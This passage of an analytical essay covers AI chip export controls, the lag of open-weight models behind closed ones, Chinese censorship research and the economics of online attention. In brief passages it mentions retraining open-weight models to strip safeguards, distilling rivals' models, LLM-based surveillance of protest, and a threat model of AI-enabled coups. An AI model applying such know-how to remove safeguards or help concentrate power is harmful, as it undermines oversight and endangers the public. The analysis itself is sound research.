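| Data centres | Many | Millions to billions of dollars | Buildings high, customers low | Moderate, by renting elsewhere |
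| Hosted frontier models | A few companies | High, unless rivals can learn from the answers | High to the developer | Moderate, with a weaker model |
| Open-weight models after release | Anyone with a copy | Almost nothing | Low | Easy |
| People and papers | Many thousands of researchers | Little for a paper, years for expertise | Low | Easy for published methods |

Even when a control works, demand for the technology affects how long a government will keep it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. Four months later, after protests from industry and allied countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

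### Chips and data centres

Chip manufacture is easier to control than encryption or released AI models because it depends on a few companies and on factories that cannot be copied over the internet. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits, and a few manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use them to make advanced chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has used this concentration to limit the compute available to Chinese companies for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability.

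The controls had a large gap because a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet instead of importing them. On 19 November 2026 the department brought in a rule to close it. The department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other places, such as Macau. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns and later turns over to such customers. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of the chips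 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about seven months to do the same. A developer who stays under the threshold can therefore train a modest model slowly, but has little chance of keeping up with the frontier. Splitting the work between sites won't help much, because training a single model requires networking the data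 centres to work as one, and the rule adds together data centres networked in this way.

The Commerce Department can't see who logs in to a server in Johor, so it relies on the companies in between, much as governments did with banks and search engines. Licence conditions in the Federal Register require some chip buyers to verify their customers' identities and block unauthorised remote users. Applicants must also list remote users from China and several other countries. A data centre that needs to buy more chips from Nvidia has a strong reason to comply.

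Early reports suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese AI developers. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the release may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts came from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days left. They are evidence only of what Chinese developers fear, but that fear suggests the developers lack a good substitute for American chips.

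The other way to evade the controls is smuggling. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want some of the chips in its data centres examined. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

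The admission shows that some chips get past the controls but gives little indication of how many. The quantity matters far more than it did for encryption. Someone who carried one disk of PGP out of the country had exported it for good, because everyone abroad could copy it, whereas a smuggler must take the same risk again for every server. Smuggling on a large scale could still defeat the controls. Chips are easy to see in a factory but much harder to follow through a chain of resellers, as Nvidia's failure to find out where its own products went suggests.

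### Hosted models, released models and methods

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, and a government can order the developer to do so. This makes hosted models easy to govern in countries where the developer has staff or revenue.

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, a rival can copy part of what the model does through distillation, which means training its own model on the more capable model's answers. Developers who can see the requests can partly control this by looking for suspicious patterns of use and blocking them. According to a person who spoke to The Business Times, one reason for Z.AI's delay was that American safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

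Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can monitor all of its use, because users can run this open-weight model without an account. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models are too large for a home computer, however. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, so such a server would cost about $58 an hour. A government could make rental companies check their customers, as it does with exporters, but because the sums are so small, it would have to monitor a very large number of rentals.

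American export law now largely reflects this point. The January 2025 rule also required licences to export model weights, but it covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted published weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The November 2026 rule tightened the controls on chips but abolished the category for model weights. During the summer, Washington also "debated a ban and declined it", according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing weights, but Moonshot could still have published its own.

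One programmer wrote PGP, but the open-weight model Kimi K3 came from a company with a large supply of chips, and only a few companies can train anything comparable. Governments can't recall models that have already been published, but they can influence which ones appear in future through the supply of chips and pressure on those companies.

Methods are the hardest layer to control. The NSA could not keep cryptography out of the journals when only a few academics worked on it, and AI research is a much bigger field. Bernstein's case suggests that an American licensing scheme for papers or code would at least face a serious challenge in court. New methods can also weaken the controls on other layers. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Z.AI has made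 up for some of the chips it could not get. Companies can keep their best methods secret for a time, but employees take what they know with them when they change jobs.

### How far behind the released models are

How long a control on hosted models lasts depends on how soon someone publishes an equally good open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest version, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

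The figure depends on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

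The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the lag on cyber abilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies may have had private models at the same level earlier, in which case the lag behind the best existing models is longer.

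For a rule that applies only to hosted models, the lag that matters is the one on the day the weights come out. On these figures, such a rule has between two and seven months before a similar ability is available to anyone with a server. A software company can repair many security holes in that time, but few other kinds of defence can be ready so quickly.

### Is it futile to regulate AI?

No country can keep out published model weights, but this does not make regulation futile, because a government can still govern how people use the models at home. A hospital or a bank has an address, a licence and a lot to lose. If an employer's software rejects applicants because of their race, a court can penalise the employer without finding the model file, whether the model runs in California or on the employer's own computer. Similarly, governments lost control of encryption software but kept convicting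 drug dealers who used it.

Private misuse is harder to govern. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home to write fraudulent e-mails is no more visible than a PGP user was in 1995. The police would have to start from the fraud and trace it back to the person, as they do with other fraud, and they would miss many offenders. They already miss many fraudsters, but people still consider laws against fraud worthwhile.

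The other argument is that if one country holds back, another will build the same thing. This was a good argument about encryption, because foreign companies were already selling hundreds of products. It is weaker for frontier models, which come mostly from a few companies in the United States and China, and the Chinese companies still want American chips enough to rent them abroad. The argument also conflicts somewhat with chip controls, because an American official who believes China will build any model the United States forbids can hardly expect the controls to prevent it. The official can hold both views if the controls only delay China, but that assumes delay is useful, in which case a domestic rule that delays a dangerous model may be useful too.

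How well a country's AI rules protect its people depends partly on where the AI is used. A country that limits what chatbots may tell children protects its own children even if no other country does the same. A country that forbids its own developers to publish a model that is good at hacking gets much less protection, because attackers abroad can still use somebody else's model against its hospitals. The futility argument is strong for this second kind of harm. Futile rules can also do harm themselves. The encryption controls left security flaws that lasted for decades, and there is some evidence that they reduced American software companies' market share.

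The strongest argument that control will erode is that reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train the first GPT-4, released in March 2023. Less than three years later, Kimi K2.5 needed just over a quarter as many, and it scores 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-4's 126. That is only about a seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the American control on closed weights would have started. A threshold based on compute will therefore miss more and more capable models over time unless regulators keep lowering it, which would eventually bring ordinary businesses under the control. Published models also remain available, and the chips to run them keep improving. For some harms, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, a control that stops nearly everyone is not enough.

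This case is persuasive about any particular ability. If nothing else changes, thousands of people will before long be able to do what only three companies can do today. It is less persuasive about the frontier, which still takes enormous amounts of compute and is where new dangers tend to appear first. Some of the fall in cost may also come from distilling frontier models, which relies on somebody else's expensive training and gets harder as safeguards improve. But none of this makes the controls permanent. The chip controls give governments time, and their value depends on how governments use it. They might use it to find control points outside AI, much as police who gave up on breaking PGP recorded suspects' keystrokes instead. Someone who uses a model to help design a virus still has to obtain DNA to make it, and the companies that sell DNA can check who is ordering and what the sequence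 is for.

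## Why the internet did not topple authoritarian governments

Four years after Barlow's Declaration, President Bill Clinton also predicted that China would fail to control the internet, in a speech meant to win votes in Congress for a trade agreement with the country. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) said that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem". He acknowledged that China was trying to crack down on the internet, but compared this to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

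Clinton was more careful in the rest of the speech than in the joke. He said that joining the World Trade Organization would not make China free overnight or guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, he had said that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. Part of his case had little to do with the internet. He argued that as people left state firms, the Communist Party would no longer be their employer, landlord and shopkeeper, and would have fewer ways to control them. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". He was therefore claiming that wider internet access would bring political freedom closer, and that China's rulers could not prevent this and still have a modern economy. By 2025 China had more than 1.1 billion internet users, and the American watchdog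 Freedom House gave it 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom, tied with Myanmar for the lowest score.

In January 2010, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton turned the hope into policy. In *Internet Freedom*, Clinton (2010) announced support for a "freedom to connect" and said the United States was paying for tools to get around censorship. She compared blog posts and viral videos to samizdat, the pamphlets that dissidents passed around in the Soviet bloc. She was more cautious than her husband had been, saying that technologies are neutral and that governments could use networks to crush dissent. She also warned that countries that censor the internet risk cutting themselves off from the progress of the next century. That warning has held up poorly, since Chinese companies built the leading open-weight AI models despite their country's censorship.

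The samizdat comparison depends on five steps happening in order. People get a connection and use it to read what their government hides. What they read changes their opinion of the government. They find that others agree and organise with them, and the government then reforms or falls. Even if each step had a 50% chance once any earlier steps had happened, all five would happen about 3% of the time.

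### How China censors

China let its people go online but restricted what they could reach. Data from abroad enters the country through a few gateways run by state-owned carriers, where equipment known as the Great Firewall inspects it. When a browser looks up the network address of a banned site, the firewall can send back a false one. It can also discard packets on their way to a banned address, or break a connection in which it detects a banned name. Chinese companies offer substitutes for many of the blocked services, such as Weibo for Twitter, so most users have little reason to miss the originals.

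The Chinese government makes domestic sites do most of their own censorship. Officials can fine or close a site that ignores their guidelines, so the sites employ their own censors, as many as 1,000 each. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) set up a private social media site inside China. They installed standard forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to stay within the rules. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, from which the researchers estimated that Chinese firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors in total. The software could hold back posts by keyword, user or network address, and each site chose its own settings. The state could therefore leave the methods and much of the cost to the firms.

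Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, distinguishes censorship by fear from what she calls friction and flooding. The government directs fear mainly at journalists and prominent users. Friction makes information harder to find, for instance by slowing a website or moving a search result. Flooding buries it under other material. Roberts told Henry Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that internet users are mostly impatient, so a small difference in effort has a large effect on what they read. Her book *Censored* likens this to a tax on information. Users may not notice the tax, because a page slowed by the firewall looks much like one on a bad connection.

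Flooding takes a great deal of labour. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, the same three researchers estimated that the government writes about 448 million social media comments a year under false identities. The writers mostly praised China and the party's revolutionary history, and they avoided controversial subjects altogether. Most observers had assumed that they argued with critics.

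### Which posts disappear

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether censors delete criticism to hide the government's faults. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, and checked later which were gone. The censors removed about 13% overall, most within a day.

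The researchers followed 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online game, and found 87 surges of discussion. They traced each surge to an event and compared the percentage of posts censored during the surge with the percentage censored at other times. On average, the percentage was 27 points higher during surges about events that might bring people together outside the government's control, such as a protest or the arrest of someone who had organised one. It was 1 point lower during surges about government policies and 4 points lower during surges about other news.

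Whether a post supported or attacked the state made no measurable difference to whether the censors removed it. They removed about 80% of both kinds in three closely studied cases of collective action, and about 10% of both in three policy debates. They left up a post that called the government of Yulin city shameless and said that its officials all had mistresses, but deleted one that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's record on compensating people for demolished homes. They also deleted rumours that iodised salt protected people from the Fukushima nuclear accident. These rumours had nothing to do with politics, but they had started a rush on the shops. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which were removed all the time.

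King and colleagues suggest that criticism is useful to the leadership because it shows which policies and local officials people hate. A crowd is dangerous to the leadership even if it gathered to praise somebody. On this account, people may read complaints, agree with them and add their own, and the censors step in only when people might act together.

The 2011 data could not show self-censorship or posts that software had stopped before publication, so the researchers ran an experiment. According to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts. The results supported the theory, and even criticism of top leaders survived. A later paper, *Dilemma of Criticism*, agrees that the evidence is strong but argues that the theory cannot explain every censorship decision. The 2011 study also predates Xi Jinping's leadership. In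 2013 China's highest court said that people could go to prison for a false and defamatory post that others shared 500 times. Critics almost certainly have less freedom to speak now than in 2011.

### What Beijing students did with an open internet

A student in Beijing could buy a tool to get past China's firewall for $25 a month or less, but surveys suggested that only about 3% to 5% of Chinese internet users did. Perhaps the others couldn't afford it, were afraid, or didn't want the blocked content. Chen and Yang ran an experiment to find out why, which they reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019.

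They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most of them at one of the country's best. They set aside the 331 who already used tools to get past the firewall and randomly divided the other 1,476. A fast, reliable tool went to 963 students free for 18 months, and the rest received none. Of the students given the tool, 650 were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news. They received newsletters about blocked news sites for the first two months and four quizzes over the next two. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Some students without the tool got the same encouragement, to check whether the material alone changed their views.

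Of the students who received only the tool, 55% activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video subscription at the same time activated the subscription. More than a quarter of those who activated the tool made little use of it. Fewer than 5% of the active users, or about six of the 313 students in the group, regularly read foreign news. The other active users spent their time on Google, YouTube and social media.

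The newsletters had little effect, but the quizzes increased students' reading. Students in the encouraged group who had activated the tool went from spending almost no time on the *New York Times* site to 5.6 minutes a week. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. The students kept reading after the payments ended. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media did not cover, the encouraged students read more than twice as much as usual. At the end of the experiment, 23% of them paid to keep the tool.

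By the final survey, which 1,372 of the original participants completed, the encouraged students knew more about events that Chinese media had censored. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, almost a percentage point less than the other students did. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale. Of the other students, 21% planned to attend graduate school abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students. But the encouraged students were no more likely to report taking part in protests. This is weak evidence, since admitting to protesting is risky and there may have been few protests to join.

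Low demand for foreign news matters as much as blocking because it allows the blocking to be loose. If people were desperate for foreign news, a government would have to close every gap, including those that companies need to trade abroad. China can leave those gaps open and interfere with cheaper tools only at sensitive times, such as the annual session of its parliament. The news that a few students did find was slow to spread. If one of them learned of a censored event, a roommate's chance of knowing about it rose by only 12.7 percentage points. Chen and Yang estimated that giving every student free tools would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by just 3 points. These findings weaken the case for the 2010 policy, which paid for tools. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

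The same simulation shows that the system could be fragile, since 98% of students would know if everyone were given free tools and encouragement. The estimate assumes that the government would not react, which it surely would, but it suggests that the students' indifference could change. They had thought foreign news would tell them little new, and changed their minds once they had read some. A sudden, visible ban can have a similar effect. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many people got past the firewall for the first time to look at pictures, and APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes how they soon moved on to banned political sites.

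### Where the internet did help protesters

There is good evidence from outside China that the internet can increase protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation*, by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020), studied the Russian protests of December 2011 against electoral fraud. Cities with more users of VK, Russia's main social network, might have protested more for other reasons, such as having more young people. To isolate VK's effect, the study used the fact that the network spread early to the home towns of students who had been in St Petersburg at the same time as its founder. A 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. VK did not seem to turn people against the government, and if anything its users supported the government more. It helped people who were already angry to organise, which China's censors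 try hardest to stop. In 2014 VK's founder left Russia, saying that he had lost control of the company to allies of the Kremlin.

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) found evidence for the earlier step, that what people read can change what they believe. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* compares the spread of mobile internet with survey answers from about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as 3G coverage grew, and fell most where the state controlled newspapers and television but did not censor the internet. The researchers found no such fall where the state did censor it, which suggests that Bill Clinton's mechanism was real but that governments could block it through censorship.

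The Arab uprisings of 2011 seemed to show that the internet could help topple authoritarian governments. In *Remarks on Internet Freedom*, Clinton (2011) recalled how Egyptians had used Facebook and Twitter to report on and coordinate their protests, until the internet was cut off across the country just after midnight on 28 January. The government had ordered access providers to disconnect their customers. But the crowds kept growing, and the political scientist Navid Hassanpour later argued that the blackout had helped spread the protests, because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

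Egypt held a free presidential election in 2012, and the army overthrew the winner a year later. Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. Tunisia kept its democracy for a decade, until its president suspended parliament in 2021. Social media had helped crowds gather, but the outcomes depended on armies, parties, courts and foreign powers. Erica Chenoweth, who studies civil resistance, calculated in 2020 that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns worldwide to remove a government had succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% had in the 2010s, even though there were more campaigns that decade.

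Protesters can still win. In November 2022, videos of protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across China faster than the censors could delete them, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though the party kept its hold on power. In September 2025, Nepal's elected government blocked 26 social media platforms. Huge protests followed, and the prime minister resigned within five days of the ban. Roberts warns that sudden, obvious censorship can backfire in this way.

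Governments still censor the internet openly. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. In January 2026 Iran cut off internet access for almost the whole country while its security forces killed thousands of people during mass protests. Freedom House's report for 2025 found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it covered and improved in 17.

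### Will AI favour freedom?

The prediction takes two forms for AI. One is that freedom will gain if democracies lead in AI. OpenAI has offered to help other countries build "democratic AI", and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values". The other is that wide access to AI will strengthen individuals against the state. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to lead but wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect AI itself to favour democracy.

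In 2010, under Hillary Clinton's policy, the United States paid to help people in China reach American websites. Access to AI has so far gone the opposite way, because American companies themselves keep China out. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership. The companies have security reasons for this, but it leaves most Chinese users with Chinese chatbots.

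Those chatbots face the same kind of liability as Chinese websites. Rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, some of which are also about politics. The limit on refusals fits Roberts's argument, because a chatbot that refuses too often makes the censorship obvious.

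For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the 2011 study, and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. Users will find it harder to notice that an answer leaves something out than that a model has refused. People who have access to a source may therefore still not find what their government hides, because with these models some of the censorship is now in the source itself.

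Publishing a model's weights weakens this control, because others can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result. But few people will look for such a version, much as few Beijing students looked for foreign news. Democracies leading in AI does not fully solve the problem either, because flooding can affect models that no Chinese official controls. Hannah Waight, Margaret Roberts and colleagues reported in 2025 that Chinese state media text had entered models' training data, and that American chatbots gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

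A better argument for optimism is that an uncensored chatbot might reach people who have no interest in politics, because it could mention a censored event while answering an ordinary question about, say, a city's history. The students in Beijing had to decide to open a foreign newspaper, and most never did. Chatbots can also persuade people, and they shifted the political opinions of British adults in experiments with almost 77,000 people (Hackenburg et al., 2025). But whoever controls a chatbot decides which views it promotes, and a state that can give its citizens a useful but censored chatbot has a much better tool than blocking web pages.

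The evidence on collective action is more discouraging. In 2013 King and colleagues thought that no machine could match the accuracy of China's human censors, which is why the system needed so many of them. Language models can now classify text by its meaning. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A month earlier OpenAI had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help build a tool for monitoring protests, apparently for Chinese security services. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described Chinese work on models that can monitor opinion in Uyghur and Tibetan, languages for which censors had been scarce.

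These reports show what officials want, but offer less evidence of how well it works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) matched records of local unrest in China with government purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it after protests. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, and this effect was weaker in places that had already bought the technology. The study covers cameras rather than chatbots, but it is direct evidence that AI can help a government prevent crowds from forming.

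AI could also affect whether a government falls once a crowd has formed. Mubarak lost power partly because his generals would not fight to keep him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check. Most of the systems it describes do not exist yet, so its argument is still a forecast, as Bill Clinton's was in 2000.

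## Why cheap speech did not give everyone an audience

Barlow's promise that anyone, anywhere could speak was most likely to hold in democracies, where governments blocked little speech. The law professor Eugene Volokh had made an economic case for it a year earlier in *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (1995). He argued that because reaching the public was expensive, the public mostly heard the rich and whatever had mass appeal. He predicted that computer networks would cut the cost of distribution to almost nothing, shifting control from record labels, broadcasters and publishers to speakers and listeners.

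Volokh began with music. A band might have 50,000 fans across the country but only a handful near any one shop, so no shop would give it shelf space. An online database could carry everything. A band could record an album for $1,000, skip the label and sell copies for $3 to $5. He expected most of the new material to be junk, but he thought competing reviewers would sort through it and listeners would choose which reviewers to trust.

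Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court gave cheap speech its best-known image in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), which struck down the indecency rules that had angered Barlow. The Court wrote that through chat rooms "any person with a phone line can become a town crier", and that web pages could make the same person a pamphleteer. A judge in the court below had gone further, finding "a relative parity among speakers". The justices also relied on a finding that users seldom come across anything online by accident, because they have to look for it.

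Volokh warned in 1995 that people who can reach the whole world still have to get it to listen, and that advertising would still cost money, in a passage he reposted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025). He claimed that wealth would matter a good deal less, not that it would stop mattering. He was right that far more people would publish. The problem is the stronger claim, made by many of his contemporaries, that influence would spread as widely as the ability to publish.

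### Attention stayed scarce

Someone with half an hour a day for news has no more time when there are ten million outlets than when there are ten. When publishing became cheap, the number of speakers grew much faster than the time people had to listen, so speakers had to compete harder for each listener. Links, search engines, ranked feeds and advertising now largely determine who gets heard, and all four tend to favour speakers who already have an audience or money.

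People link to pages they know about, and they are more likely to know about pages that already have many links. The physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert called this preferential attachment in 1999. Suppose one site has 30 links and another has 10, and each new link goes to one of them with probability proportional to its existing links. The larger site has a 75% chance of getting the next one. By the time the two sites have a total of 400 links, the average gap has grown from 20 links to 200, even if the sites are equally good. In *Extreme Democracy*, Clay Shirky analysed 2002 data on 433 blogs and found that the top 50 had half of all the inbound links.

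This process usually produces something close to a power law, in which audience falls steeply with rank. In an invented example, 10,000 political blogs share a million visits a day, and each blog's visits are proportional to one divided by its rank. The first blog gets about 102,000 visits, the hundredth about 1,020 and the five-thousandth about 20. Roughly nine blogs in ten get fewer than the average of 100, while the top ten blogs get 30% of all visits. If another 10,000 blogs join at the bottom and the total number of visits stays the same, the top ten still get 28%, and the newcomers average fewer than seven visits a day.

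Luck plays a part in who becomes popular. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which some 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw no download counts. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and saw how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly, but a middling song could finish near the top or near the bottom.

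Search engines strengthened the advantage of popular sites because Google treated links to a site as a sign of quality, and users rarely looked far down the results. The political scientist Matthew Hindman noted that in search records AOL released in 2006, covering about 657,000 people, the top result got 42% of clicks and the first page got 90%.

Social media feeds removed the need to search, so the Supreme Court's finding that people seldom come across content by accident no longer held. A feed usually ranks posts by how likely the user is to react to them. In 2023 Twitter (now X) published some of the weights in its formula, which multiplied the predicted probability of a like by 0.5 and that of a reply by 13.5. Leaving out the formula's other terms, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores about 0.12. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a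 reply scores about 0.42 and ranks higher, even if the replies are furious. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with a chronological feed for the same users. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The algorithm differs from the reviewers Volokh had in mind because users didn't pick it and its formula measures reactions rather than merit.

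Platforms rank this way because they sell advertising, and people who stay longer see more of it. Platforms such as Facebook also let speakers pay to reach people who wouldn't otherwise see their posts. In 2014 the agency Ogilvy found that an unpaid post by the brands it studied reached about 6% of their Facebook followers, down from 12% a few months earlier.

### What Hindman measured

Hindman tested the prediction in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), using traffic data that internet access providers had collected from about ten million American households. His chapter in *The Hyperlinked Society* (2008) reports that the ten most popular news and media sites received 29% of visits to such sites in February 2006, while the ten largest newspapers had 19% of print circulation and the ten largest magazines 27%. Sites ranked below 500 also did well as a group, with more than a quarter of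 the traffic. Sites in the middle lost out, and many of them belonged to regional newspapers that had once had no competitor in their city. *The True Face of Digital Democracy* (2009), a review of Hindman's book in The New Atlantis, reports that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* each had a share of online newspaper traffic about 2.5 times its share of print circulation.

Political sites received only 0.1% of all web visits, while pornography received 13%. Of the 970 political sites in the data, the top 50 had 62% of the traffic. Hindman also studied who wrote the leading political blogs. In December 2004, only 86 had more than 2,000 visitors a day, and he obtained information on 75 of the bloggers. About two-thirds had attended an elite college or university. Among the top 30 bloggers, 75% had a doctorate (he counted law degrees), compared with 20% of the opinion columnists at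 four leading newspapers. The columnists included proportionately more women and members of ethnic minorities.

*The myth of the myth of digital democracy* (2009), a review published by the London School of Economics, argued that Hindman was attacking a straw man, because few people had claimed that the internet was innately democratic. But the idea was mainstream enough for the Supreme Court to compare an internet user to a town crier. A better objection is that national concentration can rise while every reader's choice improves. Hindman acknowledged that a resident of Walla Walla, Washington, who once depended on one local paper for foreign news could now read the *Times of India*. He also conceded to WNYC Studios that the online debate was in many ways more meritocratic, though he thought this was little comfort to people "who take their lunch pails to work". The song experiment suggests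 that the debate may be less meritocratic than he allowed.

Later data confirm the concentration. CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) reported that search engines supplied nearly 23% of the traffic to a large group of news sites. In the audit's searches, from late 2017, 20 outlets received more than half of the places in Google's box of top stories. For *Dialing for Videos* (2023), Ryan McGrady and colleagues collected a sample of about 10,000 videos by guessing YouTube addresses at random. The median video had 39 views. Fewer than 4% had at least 10,000 views, but those accounted for about 94% of all views.

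Hindman's finding about who gets heard has held up less well. In 2024 the Pew Research Center studied 500 "news influencers", people with at least 100,000 followers who regularly post about current events. It found that 77% had never worked for a news organisation. Most of the influencers were men. The audience was still concentrated, but it had moved to different people.

### Who did get heard

In answer to figures like Hindman's, the law professor Yochai Benkler argued that a small blog does not need a large audience of its own, because larger blogs will pick up its best discoveries and pass them on. Hindman called this the trickle-up theory and looked at the scandals that seemed to prove it. In 2004 an anonymous poster on a conservative forum claimed that CBS had used forged documents about George W. Bush's military service. CBS eventually conceded that it could not authenticate them.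 The poster was Harry MacDougald, a prominent Atlanta lawyer and Republican activist. In 2006 an obscure blog published suggestive e-mails from Mark Foley, a congressman, to a teenage boy who had worked at the House. The blog's author was on the staff of a large gay rights group, and his superiors had stopped him from taking the e-mails to the press.

Hindman concluded that blogs had helped insiders get around their institutions. This is fair for these two cases, but it understates the role of blogs in the second. ABC News had held copies of the Foley e-mails for more than a month but reported on them only after a popular blog linked to them.

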